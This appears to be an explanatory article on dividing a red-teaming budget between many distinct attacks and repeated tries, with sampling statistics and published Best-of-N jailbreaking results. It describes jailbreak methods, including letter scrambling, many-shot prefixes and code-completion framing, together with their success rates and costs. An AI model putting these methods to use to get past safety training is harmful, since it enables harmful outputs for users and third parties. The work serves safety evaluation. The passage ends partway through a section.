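# Dividing a red-teaming budget between many distinct attacks and repeated tries of the strongest

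## Attacks, attempts and what tail risk means

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before somebody hostile does. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this mostly means writing prompts to draw out behaviour the developer has trained the model to avoid, such as composing a phishing email or explaining how to make a toxic gas. Each prompt takes computing time, and a person or a program has to check the response, so a red team works to a budget. An attempt is one prompt sent and one response received. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, the team could try 1,000 different attacks once each, or ten attacks 100 times each.

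A team can divide its attempts among many distinct attacks (breadth) or use them to get more responses to the same attack (repetition). Two attacks are distinct only if they use different techniques. Asking in another language and asking inside a piece of fiction are distinct attacks, but two paraphrases of the same fictional set-up are one attack. The target is the model together with any filters or other defences around it. A goal is one harmful behaviour that the team tries to elicit, usually an item from a published benchmark. Many teams mix breadth and repetition through adaptive search, where the results so far shape the next prompt.

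Repetition would be a waste of money if a prompt always got the same response. Usually it does not.

### Why one prompt gets different responses

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns those scores into probabilities, and a decoder may then draw the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top scorer. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

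P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the first token of a response has only two candidates, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, and the refusal scores four points higher. The compliant opening then has about a 1.8% chance at temperature 1, 12% at temperature 2 and 0.03% at temperature 0.5. The model computes each later token from the text so far, so an unlikely compliant opening can make the whole response compliant.

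At temperature zero the decoder always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the output should be the same every time. On real servers it often isn't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and his colleagues gave a Qwen3 model the same harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 shared their first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The team attributes the differences to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and a server changes that order depending on how many users' requests it is processing together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, those last digits decide which one is chosen. After the team switched to routines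 that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation for outputs that still change at temperature zero.

A model can refuse a harmful request on one try and comply on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once over the 20 runs. Over just the five runs at temperature zero, the share was 5 to 12%, and over the five at temperature 1 it was 13 to 24%. Some of the changes at temperature zero came from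 the labelling model and not from the target.

These figures probably overstate how often models respond inconsistently to plainly dangerous requests. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text had unstable labels, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. The models were also small, and the requests used no attack technique. Still, the experiment establishes that one response to a prompt is only a sample of the responses the model could give.

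A tester may not be able to switch off the randomness in any case. Anthropic instructs developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces an error message saying that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. This is less of a loss for red teaming than it sounds, since real users get the random version too. The older habit of judging an attack on a single greedy response misled people. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that this habit makes models look more robust than they are. A prompt that succeeds once in a hundred random draws will nearly always look like a refusal under greedy decoding.

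### The judge, the elicitation probability and the success rate

A judge decides whether the text the target returns counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases whose absence counts as a successful attack, a trained classifier, or a second language model with written instructions. Many judges give a score between 0 and 1, and Beyer and colleagues count an attempt as successful if its score is above a chosen threshold. The team wants to know whether an expert applying the developer's policy would call the response harmful, and the judge only approximates that expert's judgment. Judges can mislabel both harmful and harmless responses, so every success rate is the rate of responses that some judge labelled harmful.

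Given a target, a judge and a fixed prompt, there is some chance that a single response will show the harmful behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability. For a prompt x,

p(x) = P(a response drawn from the target for prompt x shows the behaviour)

One attempt gives only a yes or a no. To estimate p(x), a team samples many responses to the same prompt and calculates the share that the judge marks as successes. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts that seem not to work have small elicitation probabilities, above zero but below 0.01. The probability depends on both the prompt and the target, so changing the temperature, hidden instructions or filter can change it.

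Published results seldom give elicitation probabilities. They give attack success rates, and the name is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, whereas the usual figure is the share of goals that the attacker reached. With G goals and N attempts at each,

ASR@N = (number of goals with at least one success in N attempts) / G

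ASR@1 allows one attempt per goal. Some authors write attacker pass@k for the same quantity, with k in place of N.

How far apart ASR@1 and ASR@N can lie follows from the elicitation probability. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of failing N independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^N, and so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work this out for an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01). Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, even though the attack has not improved. The formula assumes that p stays the same and that attempts are independent. These are reasonable assumptions for sending one prompt repeatedly in new conversations, but not for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

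A comparison of attacks can therefore be invalid if it leaves out N. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a model from 2023. An attack that varied the decoding settings had a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for one that appended a machine-optimised string to the request. But the first attack's result was picked from 392 responses per goal, while the second had only one response. With p as low as 0.01, a prompt would produce at least one success in 392 responses 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which attack was better.

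### Differences between attacks and chance within one

Two targets can have the same average ASR@1 and respond very differently to repeated attempts. Suppose each is tested with 100 prompts, one for each of 100 goals, and has an average ASR@1 of 1%. On the first target, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.01, so ASR@90 is about 60%. On the second, one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, so ASR@90 is still 1%.

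Statisticians separate the two cases with a rule called the law of total variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to ordinary tests of ability, where some of the variation in scores comes from questions differing in difficulty and some from the model giving different answers to the same question. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a similar split for reworded questions. It carries over to red teaming with prompts in the place of questions. Let Y be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the elicitation probability of a prompt picked at random. Then

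Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) measures how much p varies between prompts, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance due to chance within a single prompt. These terms are 0 and 0.0099 for the evenly leaky target, and 0.0099 and 0 for the target with one hole, so both targets have the same total variance.

This matters for the budget because a team that tries every prompt once observes only the total number of successes. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, it would see about ten successes on either target. Without trying some prompts again, it could not tell whether it had found ten reliable attacks or ten that succeeded by chance. Wang notes, however, that averaging over repeated answers reduces the random variation within each question but not the differences between questions. A team that tries ten attacks 100 times each will know those ten well but have no information about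 any others.

In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the mix of the two kinds of variation changed while the average stayed roughly constant. They took 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models, and drew 49 responses to every request under each of 49 decoding settings. The one-attempt success rate (ASR@1) stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had been succeeding did so less often, while others went from a success rate of practically zero to slightly above it, which is enough when there are 49 tries. Anyone looking only at ASR@1 would have concluded that temperature made little difference to safety.

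### Three ways to measure the tail

Tail risk is the risk from failures too rare to show in a small test but likely to occur at the scale of real use or of a sustained attack. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries (their word for single prompts), while deployed models process billions a day. They define three quantities in terms of the elicitation probabilities of n queries x_1, …, x_n.

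Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries:

max p(x_i)

The risk from the worst of n random queries tends to rise with n, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme query. The worst of 100 typically lies around the top 1% of all queries, and the worst of 10,000 around the top 0.01%. Jones and colleagues use this pattern to forecast risk in large deployments from small tests.

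Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold τ:

P(p(x) > τ)

With τ = 0.5, a query counts only if it produces the behaviour more often than not.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n queries gets one response:

1 − (1 − p(x_1)) × (1 − p(x_2)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

If all n queries are the same prompt, this turns back into 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula for repetition.

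The three can disagree badly. Here are invented figures for three sets of 10,000 queries:

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (τ = 0.5) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 for every query | 0.0001 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.9 for one query, 0 for the rest | 0.9 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.6 for 100 queries, 0 for the rest | 0.6 | 1% | almost 100% |

The top row matters in practice. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of Claude models from 2024 with up to 500,000 queries asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. They found that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

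For a persistent attacker, worst-query risk matters most, because the attacker needs one good prompt and can then repeat it. A prompt with elicitation probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to work. That is one or two attempts at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.0001, by which time the provider may well have closed the account. The n in the definition is then the number of different prompts the attacker can try before settling on one, so worst-query risk is higher for a patient attacker with many ideas than for a hurried one.

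A developer who patches specific weaknesses has more use for behaviour frequency, which measures how common it is for a prompt to produce the behaviour most of the time. Engineers can reproduce and study such a prompt, then test it again after the fix. Behaviour frequency does not capture the evenly leaky case, where no prompt stands out. In that case, the developer would have to lower the probability across all prompts, through further training or an output filter.

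Aggregate risk matters most for a service with millions of ordinary users. Hardly any of them are looking for the worst prompt, and few will send the same prompt twice, but together they receive an enormous number of responses. If ten million queries arrive in a day and each has a one in ten million chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure that day is about 63%. A test of 1,000 such queries before release would find no serious failures 99.99% of the time.

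Estimating accidental failures among ordinary users requires a sample of what those users ask. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. A red team's prompts differ from ordinary traffic by design, so its 1,000 attempts, however divided, are mainly evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

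## The arithmetic of dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a red team has one target, one goal and enough money for B attempts. It picks M attacks and tries each n times, so B = Mn. At n = 1 the team tries B different attacks once each, and at n = B it spends the whole budget repeating one attack. The best n depends on what the team wants to find out, and a simple model is enough to work it out in most cases.

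The two-level model treats each attack's elicitation probability p as a random draw from a pool of possible attacks. Each attempt with that attack then succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses this model for repeated tests of ability, where each exam question has its own p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to red teaming, where each harmful request has its own p. The pool's mean, μ = E[p], is the chance that one attempt with a randomly picked attack succeeds.

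The pool is the shakiest part of the model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates something definite only if the tester has specified the conditions the attacker works under and a distribution of attacks and goals. Few red teams draw their attacks at random. In practice, the pool is whatever attacks this team would come up with using its current methods, and two attacks that rely on the same trick are not really separate draws from it.

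### Getting a first success

The simplest aim is to make the target fail at least once. With one attack, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which averages E[(1 − p)^n] over the pool. The M attacks are independent draws, so

P(all B attempts fail) = (E[(1 − p)^n])^M

Jensen's inequality shows which n makes this smallest. It states that for a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power n is convex, so E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − μ)^n, and therefore

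(E[(1 − p)^n])^M ≥ (1 − μ)^B

The two sides are equal at n = 1. No other division of the budget has a lower chance of ending with nothing, so among untested attacks of equal cost, breadth wins. (If every attack had the same p, the two sides would be equal for any n and the division would make no difference.)

Each time an attack fails, the estimated chance that it will work on the next try falls. For example, in what this section calls the sparse pool, 1% of attacks succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do. A new attack from this pool has a 0.1% chance of working on its first try. An attack that has already failed ten times is more likely to be one of those that never work, and its chance on the eleventh try is only about 0.035%. Every further try on it is therefore worth less than a try on a new attack.

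Once an attack has succeeded, repeating it is more likely to produce another success than trying a new one. In the sparse pool, an attack that has worked once must be one of the good ones, so its next attempt has a 10% chance of success, a hundred times that of a new attack. In general, B attempts with an attack of known success probability p succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, while B new attacks do so with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^B. The known attack is therefore better exactly when p > μ. Somebody who only wants another harmful response is better off repeating any attack that works more often than the pool's average. A tester gains less from repetition, because a tenth success with the same attack doesn't add a new weakness to the list.

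The assumption that attacks use equal resources is often false. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks can draw the same number of responses but use different amounts of computing, since some need extra models or long calculations before anything is sent to the target. In their benchmark, one attack ran 250 optimisation steps to produce a string of text, then drew a single response per goal. The table gives the chance of at least one success in the sparse pool with a budget worth 1,000 attempts, first when preparing an attack uses none of the budget, and then when preparing each attack uses as much as ten attempts.

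| Tries per attack | Free attacks: number tried | Chance of a success | Costly attacks: number tried | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 63% | 90 | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 48% | 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 9% |

If attacks are free to prepare, trying each one ten times causes a modest loss, which becomes severe at 100 tries. If preparation uses part of the budget, trying an attack only once wastes most of what the team spent preparing it. About ten tries per attack is then best, and 100 is still far too many.

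### Estimating the average risk

A team may want an estimate of μ and not just one success. The obvious estimate is the share of all B attempts that succeeded. Its variance combines the two kinds of variation from the law of total variance, the differences between attacks and the chance within each one:

Var(estimate) = Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(Mn)

Since Mn = B, the second term is the same however the team divides the budget. The first term shrinks as M grows, so trying each attack once is again best if a new attack uses no more of the budget than a repeat. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for estimating averages over prompts, in an idealised setting where the supply of independent prompts is unlimited and a new prompt uses no more of the budget than a repeat.

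On an ordinary benchmark, one of the two terms can be much larger than the other. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a budget of calls between questions, rewordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the procedure added new questions until it had used all 170 left after a pilot of 30, and only then added rewordings. Moving the budget to questions and rewordings roughly halved the error. The variance may divide differently for attacks on a well-defended model, since many attacks could have small and similar values of p.

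Costs change this answer too. Let each new attack cost as much to prepare as c attempts, so that the whole test costs M(c + n). Substituting this into the variance and minimising over n gives

best n = √(c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p))

A team should repeat each attack more when attacks are expensive or when results vary a lot between tries of the same attack, and less when attacks differ a lot from each other. The best number of tries grows with the square root of an attack's price, so a hundredfold rise in price justifies only ten times as many tries.

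Suppose c = 100, the mean is 0.05 and Var(p) is 0.0075. Then E[p²] = 0.0075 + 0.05² = 0.01, so E[p(1 − p)] = 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and the best n is √(100 × 0.04 / 0.0075), or about 23. A budget worth 12,300 attempts pays for 100 attacks with 23 tries each, which gives a standard error (the typical size of the error) of about one percentage point. Spending the same budget on 121 attacks tried once, or on 20 attacks tried 500 times, gives a standard error of about two points. Any n from 10 to 50 gives a standard error within about 6% of the smallest possible, which helps because no team knows Var(p) before it starts.

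### What single tries cannot show

A team that tries each attack only once cannot tell a target where every attack occasionally works from one where a few attacks always work, even if it tries a million attacks. Suppose every attack has p = 0.001 on the first target, while on the second, one attack in 1,000 always works and the others never do. Any given record of single tries is then as likely on the first target as on the second.

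Repeating the successful attacks does help. If an attack that worked once works ten more times in a row, the target almost certainly has a hole. On the evenly leaky target, there would be a 99% chance that all ten repeats fail.

Single tries also cause a problem for confidence intervals, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves for ordinary benchmarks. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The paper considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. If the five runs of a task always agree, one run per task gives exactly the right average. But a tester with only one run per task can't know that they agree, so a valid interval has to stay wide. The paper's method uses 1,100 runs. It runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then uses the number of disagreements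 to narrow the interval. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The gains are largest when repeated runs mostly agree, so a red team whose attacks work half the time should expect smaller ones.

How much can a team learn about the pool from n tries per attack? The answer depends on the moments of p, which are the averages E[p], E[p²], E[p³] and so on. The chance of seeing x successes in n tries is

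P(x successes) = C(n, x) × E[p^x (1 − p)^(n − x)]

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x things out of n. Multiplying out the bracket gives powers of p up to p^n and no higher. Two pools with the same first n moments therefore produce the same data, a limit that Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, use to show how far any method can get. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) traces the result to a 1963 paper by Teicher and notes that it holds even for unlimited samples.

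The share of attacks that would work at least once in N tries is 1 − E[(1 − p)^N], where p is an attack's chance of success on a single try. This share equals ASR@N when each attack in the list has its own goal, and it depends on the first N moments of p. For N = 2 it is 2E[p] − E[p²]. One try per attack gives an estimate of E[p] but not of E[p²], so it isn't enough to estimate even ASR@2.

The missing moments can matter a lot. In the sparse pool, 1% of attacks work 10% of the time. Suppose that in a mixed pool, about one attack in 400 works 20% of the time and the rest work about 0.05% of the time. Both pools have E[p] = 0.001 and E[p²] = 0.0001, so a team that tries 10,000 attacks twice each should expect the same results from either pool: about 18 attacks with one success and one attack with two. But if the team tried each attack 1,000 times, about 40% of the attacks in the mixed pool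 would work at least once, compared with 1% in the sparse pool.

Real attacks also differ in ways that a single try doesn't reveal. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, using the HarmBench set of harmful requests. The attack that makes random changes to the text of a request had the lower ASR@1, but it had a higher success rate than the other attack by the 15th attempt.

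Sometimes a few tries per unit are enough to estimate a pool. Tian and colleagues imagine flipping each of a large collection of coins twice, where each coin has its own bias. If two heads, two tails and the two mixed orders each turn up for a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be fair, because any real spread in the biases would produce too many matching pairs. In the worst case, though, no method can recover a pool from t tries per unit with an average error below 1/(4t), however many units it has. This error is the average distance that probabilities in the estimated pool would have to move to match the true one. For ten tries the bound is 0.025, which is larger than the elicitation probabilities that matter for rare failures. Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, similarly find that when a pool's probabilities follow a smooth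 curve, the number of tries determines which features of the curve a statistician can recover at all, and the number of units determines how precisely.

### When nothing succeeds

Many tests of a well-defended model end with no successes. Suppose n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, all fail. The upper 95% limit on p is the largest value that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time. It satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is close to 3/n when p is small, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

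Drug regulators rely on it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that a reader of such a trial should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how many patients they followed. A red team must answer similar questions about its judge and its list of attacks.

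The limit applies to different things depending on how the team spent its budget. If it tried one attack 1,000 times, that attack's p is below about 0.3%, but the result is no evidence about any other attack. If it tried 1,000 different attacks once each, the 0.3% limit applies to the pool's mean p. The pool could still contain attacks that always work. If one in 400 did, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 8% of the time.

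In a mixed design, the limit a team can put on the pool's mean success rate depends on the number of attacks, however often the team repeats them, unless it makes further assumptions about the pool. If a team tries ten randomly drawn attacks 100 times each with no success, it can put each attack's success rate below about 3%, but the pool's mean could be as high as 26%. Even if a quarter of all attacks worked every time, ten random ones would all fail more than 5% of the time. Reporting 3/1,000 as the limit on the mean would be a mistake, because the 1,000 attempts involve only ten draws from the pool.

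The same thing happens with goals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, sent randomly scrambled requests to two open-weight models behind a defence, 100 times for each of 100 goals, and reached none of the goals. Their upper limit for the share of goals that this attack can reach in 100 tries is 3.6%, although they made 10,000 attempts on each model. (It is 3.6% and not 3% because they used a two-sided interval, which puts only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

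### Estimating success over many attempts

When some attempts do succeed, the team can estimate how often an attack would work within k tries. The tempting method is to compute the observed success rate p̂ = c/n, from c successes in n attempts, and put it into the formula 1 − (1 − p̂)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives answers that are too low on average. They were measuring how often a model writes at least one working program in k tries, and their alternative was

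estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked without replacement from the n recorded ones, are all failures. Suppose a team has one success in ten attempts and wants to estimate pass@5. Five attempts picked at random from the ten will include the success half the time, so the estimate is 50%. Using the observed 10% success rate as the chance of success on each try gives a lower estimate of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

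*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any k of the n attempts form a k-try test, and the chance that this test contains a success is exactly the probability being estimated. Averaging over all groups of k keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less noisy.

The other method fails because of Jensen's inequality again. The observed rate p̂ varies around the true rate p, and (1 − p)^k is convex in p, so the average of (1 − p̂)^k is higher than (1 − p)^k, and the method overestimates the chance that every try fails. With p = 0.01 and n = k = 100, the true chance of at least one success is 63%, but the method's estimate averages about 47%. Over a third of the time, the team would see no successes and report zero. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. A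 team that draws more responses would tend to report a higher ASR@k for the same target, so the figure can't be used to compare tests of different sizes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the unbiased estimator to attacks, as do Zhang and colleagues.

The estimator needs at least k attempts, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* includes a proof that no unbiased estimator exists when the number of attempts, n, is smaller than k. This is the same limit as the one on moments, since n tries carry no information about powers of p beyond the n-th. Estimating for a k larger than n requires an assumption about the shape of the pool, such as the Beta distributions that Tironi and colleagues and Feng and colleagues fit.

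All of this assumes that the attempts are separate. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks always produced the same prompt, and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so their hundred attempts were copies of a single attempt. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in their main results. A low ratio suggests that attempts were copied but does not prove it, because a filter that blocks every attempt also returns the same refusal each time.

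### Screening widely, then repeating the hits

Together, these results support a two-stage design. The team first tries as many different attacks as it can, once each if new attacks use little of the budget and several times each if they use a lot. It then repeats the attacks that worked and estimates their elicitation probabilities from the new attempts only, because counting the successes that got those attacks selected would bias the estimates upward. For example, if an attack with p = 0.1 is selected after succeeding on its only screening try and then gets ten new tries, counting all eleven gives an average estimate of 18% instead of 10%. The same bias inflates the estimate for whichever attack looks best after any search.

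Suppose a team tries each of 10,000 attacks once, without knowing whether the pool is sparse or mixed. It should expect about ten hits in either case. It then gives each hit 100 fresh tries, for 1,000 more attempts. If the pool is sparse, every hit will work about ten times out of 100, but if it is mixed, about half the hits will work some twenty times and the rest will almost never work again. The team can therefore tell the pools apart with reasonable confidence after 11,000 attempts, whereas trying every attack twice would take 20,000 and leave them indistinguishable.

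Repeating only the hits is enough because an attack that fails its first try contributes nothing to the average of p × p. Multiplying the share of attacks that are hits by the share of the hits' fresh tries that succeed gives an unbiased estimate of E[p²], and r fresh tries per hit give the moments up to E[p^(r+1)] in the same way. However, these estimates are noisy. With ten hits, chance strongly affects how many come from each part of the pool.

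The screening stage misses most of the weaknesses it is looking for. Among 10,000 attacks from the sparse pool, about 100 would work 10% of the time, and trying each once finds about ten of those. Repeating the hits helps estimate how many were missed. An attack with p = 0.1 had a one-in-ten chance of being found, so each such hit represents about ten similar attacks in the list. For the same reason, a hit that never works again deserves attention. It may be a mistake by the judge, but it may also be one of thousands of attacks that each work once in 2,000 tries, which matters for a service with millions of users.

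*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a more automatic way to divide the second stage. It runs a pilot on every question, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. For an attack that succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so an attack that works half the time gets about five times as many further tries as one that works 1% of the time. This is efficient for estimating the average over a fixed list. But an attack with no successes in the pilot gets no further tries, because its measured standard deviation is zero. With p = 0.01 and ten pilot tries, this happens 90% of the time. A team interested in rare failures would have to guarantee every attack some minimum number of further tries.

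Such a minimum also makes sense when the team runs out of new attacks. With 1,000 attempts and only 200 distinct attacks, trying each once uses a fifth of the budget. If the team is still looking for new weaknesses, the most promising attacks to retry are those that have failed the fewest times, so it should try every failed attack a second time before trying any a third time.

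## How success grows when an attack is repeated

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the best-known way of repeating one attack many times. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its safety training should prevent, and N is the maximum number of attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that takes a harmful request and randomly shuffles letters inside words, switches letters between upper and lower case and alters an occasional character, while keeping the request readable to a person. The program sends the scrambled request to the target model and passes the response to a judge, then repeats this with a fresh scramble until the judge reports a success or N attempts have failed. Earlier failures don't affect later scrambles, so the search is not adaptive.

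The method falls between breadth and repetition. Each attempt uses a new string with its own elicitation probability, but the technique never changes, so 10,000 scrambles of a request still count as one attack.

### Results at up to 10,000 attempts

Hughes and colleagues tested models that were current in 2024 on 159 requests from HarmBench, sampling at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers then checked every flagged response by hand. They accepted a response if it gave information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete. The table gives the share of goals reached with text.

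| Attempts per goal | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 41% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 63% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 78% | 50% |

A single plain request worked for 0.6% of the goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The same method also works with images and audio. With 7,200 attempts per goal, images of the request in random fonts, colours and positions succeeded on 56% of goals against GPT-4o. Recordings with random changes of speed, pitch and background noise succeeded on 59% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reasoning models were vulnerable too. Hughes and colleagues included OpenAI's o1 in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025, and a team member reported a 69% success rate for the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, in the comments on a forum post also titled *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*.

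The cost of reaching each additional goal rises as an attack is repeated. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 attempts per goal cost about $14 in total and reached about 65 goals, or 21 cents a goal. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts per goal cost $1,200 more and reached about 24 more goals, at roughly $50 each.

Adding another technique to scrambling was far more efficient than repeating scrambling alone. Many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of example exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before the real request. On its own, it succeeded on only 6.3% of the goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues combined it with scrambling and reached 74% of the goals after 218 attempts each, whereas scrambling alone needed 6,000. By 6,000 attempts, the combination had reached 89%. A red team that has another technique available should therefore consider adding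 it before running thousands more scrambles.

### Scrambling compared with resending

Some of this growth might come from just asking many times. To check, Hughes and colleagues sent each request unchanged 500 times at temperature 1. Over the same number of attempts, scrambling reached 57% of the goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 22 times as many as resending did, and 66% on GPT-4o, about 3.5 times as many. This implies that resending reached about 3% on Claude and 19% on GPT-4o. One sentence in the paper seems to swap the two models' results, so the rates here follow its table of costs.

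The team also ran both methods at temperature zero. Resending an unchanged request then barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scrambling still worked, with final success rates between 0.7 and 28 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. Random changes to the prompt can therefore replace much of the randomness in the response.

The advantage of scrambling depends on the target. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, with no defence around it. Unchanged requests reached 52 goals, paraphrases 69 and scrambled requests 89. Presenting the request as a code-completion task reached 95 goals with the same prompt every time. About half of those attempts succeeded, compared with 11% for scrambling. On this target, repeating the stronger technique unchanged was slightly more effective than varying a weaker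 one. Such comparisons are valid only if the same judge scores all the attempts. Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate for repeated unchanged requests of 100% when the judge only looks for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model assesses the answers.

A scrambled prompt that has worked once often fails when sent again. Hughes and colleagues resent each successful text prompt 100 times at temperature 1. On average, the prompts worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and about 15% on the two Gemini models. The average across all six models was 29%. At temperature zero, prompts tended to either always work or always fail. Successful image prompts worked again 25% of the time on average, and audio prompts 15%.

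Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness and does not discover reliable prompts. That is fair, but a prompt that works 46% of the time is also exceptional, since most goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet survived 100 fresh scrambles. As with any attack that has already worked once, a successful string is likely to be better than average. For a given goal, if p is the elicitation probability of a random scramble, the average success rate on resending is

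E[p²] / E[p]

which is larger than E[p] whenever scrambles differ.

A team could also draw several responses to every scramble from the start. Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 variants of each request and 300 responses to each variant. In the statistical model he fits to the results, variants of a request differ widely in success rate, but none can exceed a ceiling that depends on the request. The typical ceiling was about 7% for Gemma-2-9B and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another response to the same variant helps almost as much as a new variant while the number of responses per variant is well below one divided by the ceiling, which is about 15 for Gemma and 2 for Llama. Drawing hundreds of responses to each variant would waste most of the budget on either model.

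Biroli made most of his variants by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. A customer of a closed model cannot do this, but he found the same structure with scrambled text.

### Why the average follows a power law

For one goal, let q be the average elicitation probability over all scrambles of the request. Each attempt uses a fresh scramble, so the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − q)^N, or roughly e^(−qN), which falls exponentially as N grows.

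Averaged over goals, success grows much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that on most models it roughly follows a power law,

−log ASR@N ≈ a × N^(−b)

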